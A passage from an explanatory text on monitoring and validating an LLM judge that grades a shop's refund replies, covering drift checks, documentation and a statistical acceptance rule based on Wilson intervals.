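Changes to the harness are easy to overlook, but in JudgeSense one such change made Claude Haiku 4.5 much less consistent. The judge model can also change unnoticed because, as Commey points out, providers sometimes update models without a new version number. The shop should use a fixed version where the provider offers one.

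Regular checks can catch changes that nobody announces. Husain and Shankar suggest reviewing 10 to 20 outputs a week and doing a larger review of at least 100 fresh outputs, typically every two to four weeks. They also recommend a review after an incident or a rise in complaints. FORSMILE reports that people at Netflix regrade about 300 items a week and retune the judge if it has drifted. At the shop's new failure rate of 25%, 20 replies would include about five wrong ones, which may be enough to notice a new kind of mistake but are far too few to measure the true negative rate.

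A Judge Card covers most of what the shop should record about the judge and its settings. To document the revisions, the shop should add the number of prompts it tried, the reason for each change and each prompt's development score. It should also record which version of the rubric each label follows and each use of the held-out set. Without the number of prompts, nobody can later estimate how inflated the best development score is.

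According to Lagonsin (2026) in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Google's October 2026 guidance says that a team should rerun the judge to check its stability, compare it with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, and use several judges. Separate judges can each grade one criterion, and at least two different models should grade the same output.

The first two steps match checks the shop already makes. The advice on using several judges is less convincing for monitoring. Google suggests that comparing models can reveal a decline in quality without immediate human review. This works when only one model gets worse, but Kohli's nine judges often made the same mistakes, and two judges that both miss a new kind of error will keep agreeing. Lagonsin's account also omits a held-out set and the events that should lead to a new audit, so a team following it would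 need to add both.

### An acceptance rule for the refund judge

The shop should write down its acceptance rule before it runs the held-out set. Of the 4,000 replies a week, about 1,000 are wrong under the new rubric and 3,000 are correct. Suppose staff have time to check 300 false alarms a week, and the shop is prepared to miss up to 300 wrong replies. The judge then needs a true positive rate of at least 0.90 and a true negative rate of at least 0.70. Since the audit only estimates these rates, the rule applies to the lower ends of their 95% Wilson intervals:

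1. Two identical runs agree on at least 95% of the development replies, and no more than 1% of verdicts are unreadable.
2. Adding headings and bullet points to those replies changes the pass rate by no more than three points, about twice what noise typically produces.
3. On the held-out set, the interval for the true negative rate lies entirely above 0.70.
4. On the held-out set, the interval for the true positive rate lies entirely above 0.90.

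The shop draws 400 held-out replies at random, and people fail 100 and pass 300. With these numbers, the judge has to catch at least 79 of the wrong replies and pass at least 281 of the correct ones. A judge with a true negative rate of 0.70 would meet the third condition about 3% of the time, compared with about 65% at a rate of 0.80 and about 96% at 0.85. The shop should therefore keep revising until the development results are well above the minimum, since a failed check requires another 400 labels.

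Suppose the revised prompt meets the first two conditions, catches 82 of the 100 wrong replies and passes 284 of the 300 correct ones. The intervals for these two rates are 0.73 to 0.88 and 0.92 to 0.97, so the shop accepts the prompt. If the judge had caught only 75 wrong replies, the shop shouldn't have lowered the threshold or tried another prompt on the same replies. It could have moved those replies into the development set, revised the prompt further and then labelled a new held-out sample.

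After acceptance, the shop labels 50 random replies a week, which gives it about 50 wrong replies every four weeks. It reopens the revision if the judge catches fewer than 35 of them. If the true negative rate is still 0.82, the judge will miss that threshold by chance about 1% of the time. If the rate has fallen back to 0.60, the check will detect the drop about 90% of the time.
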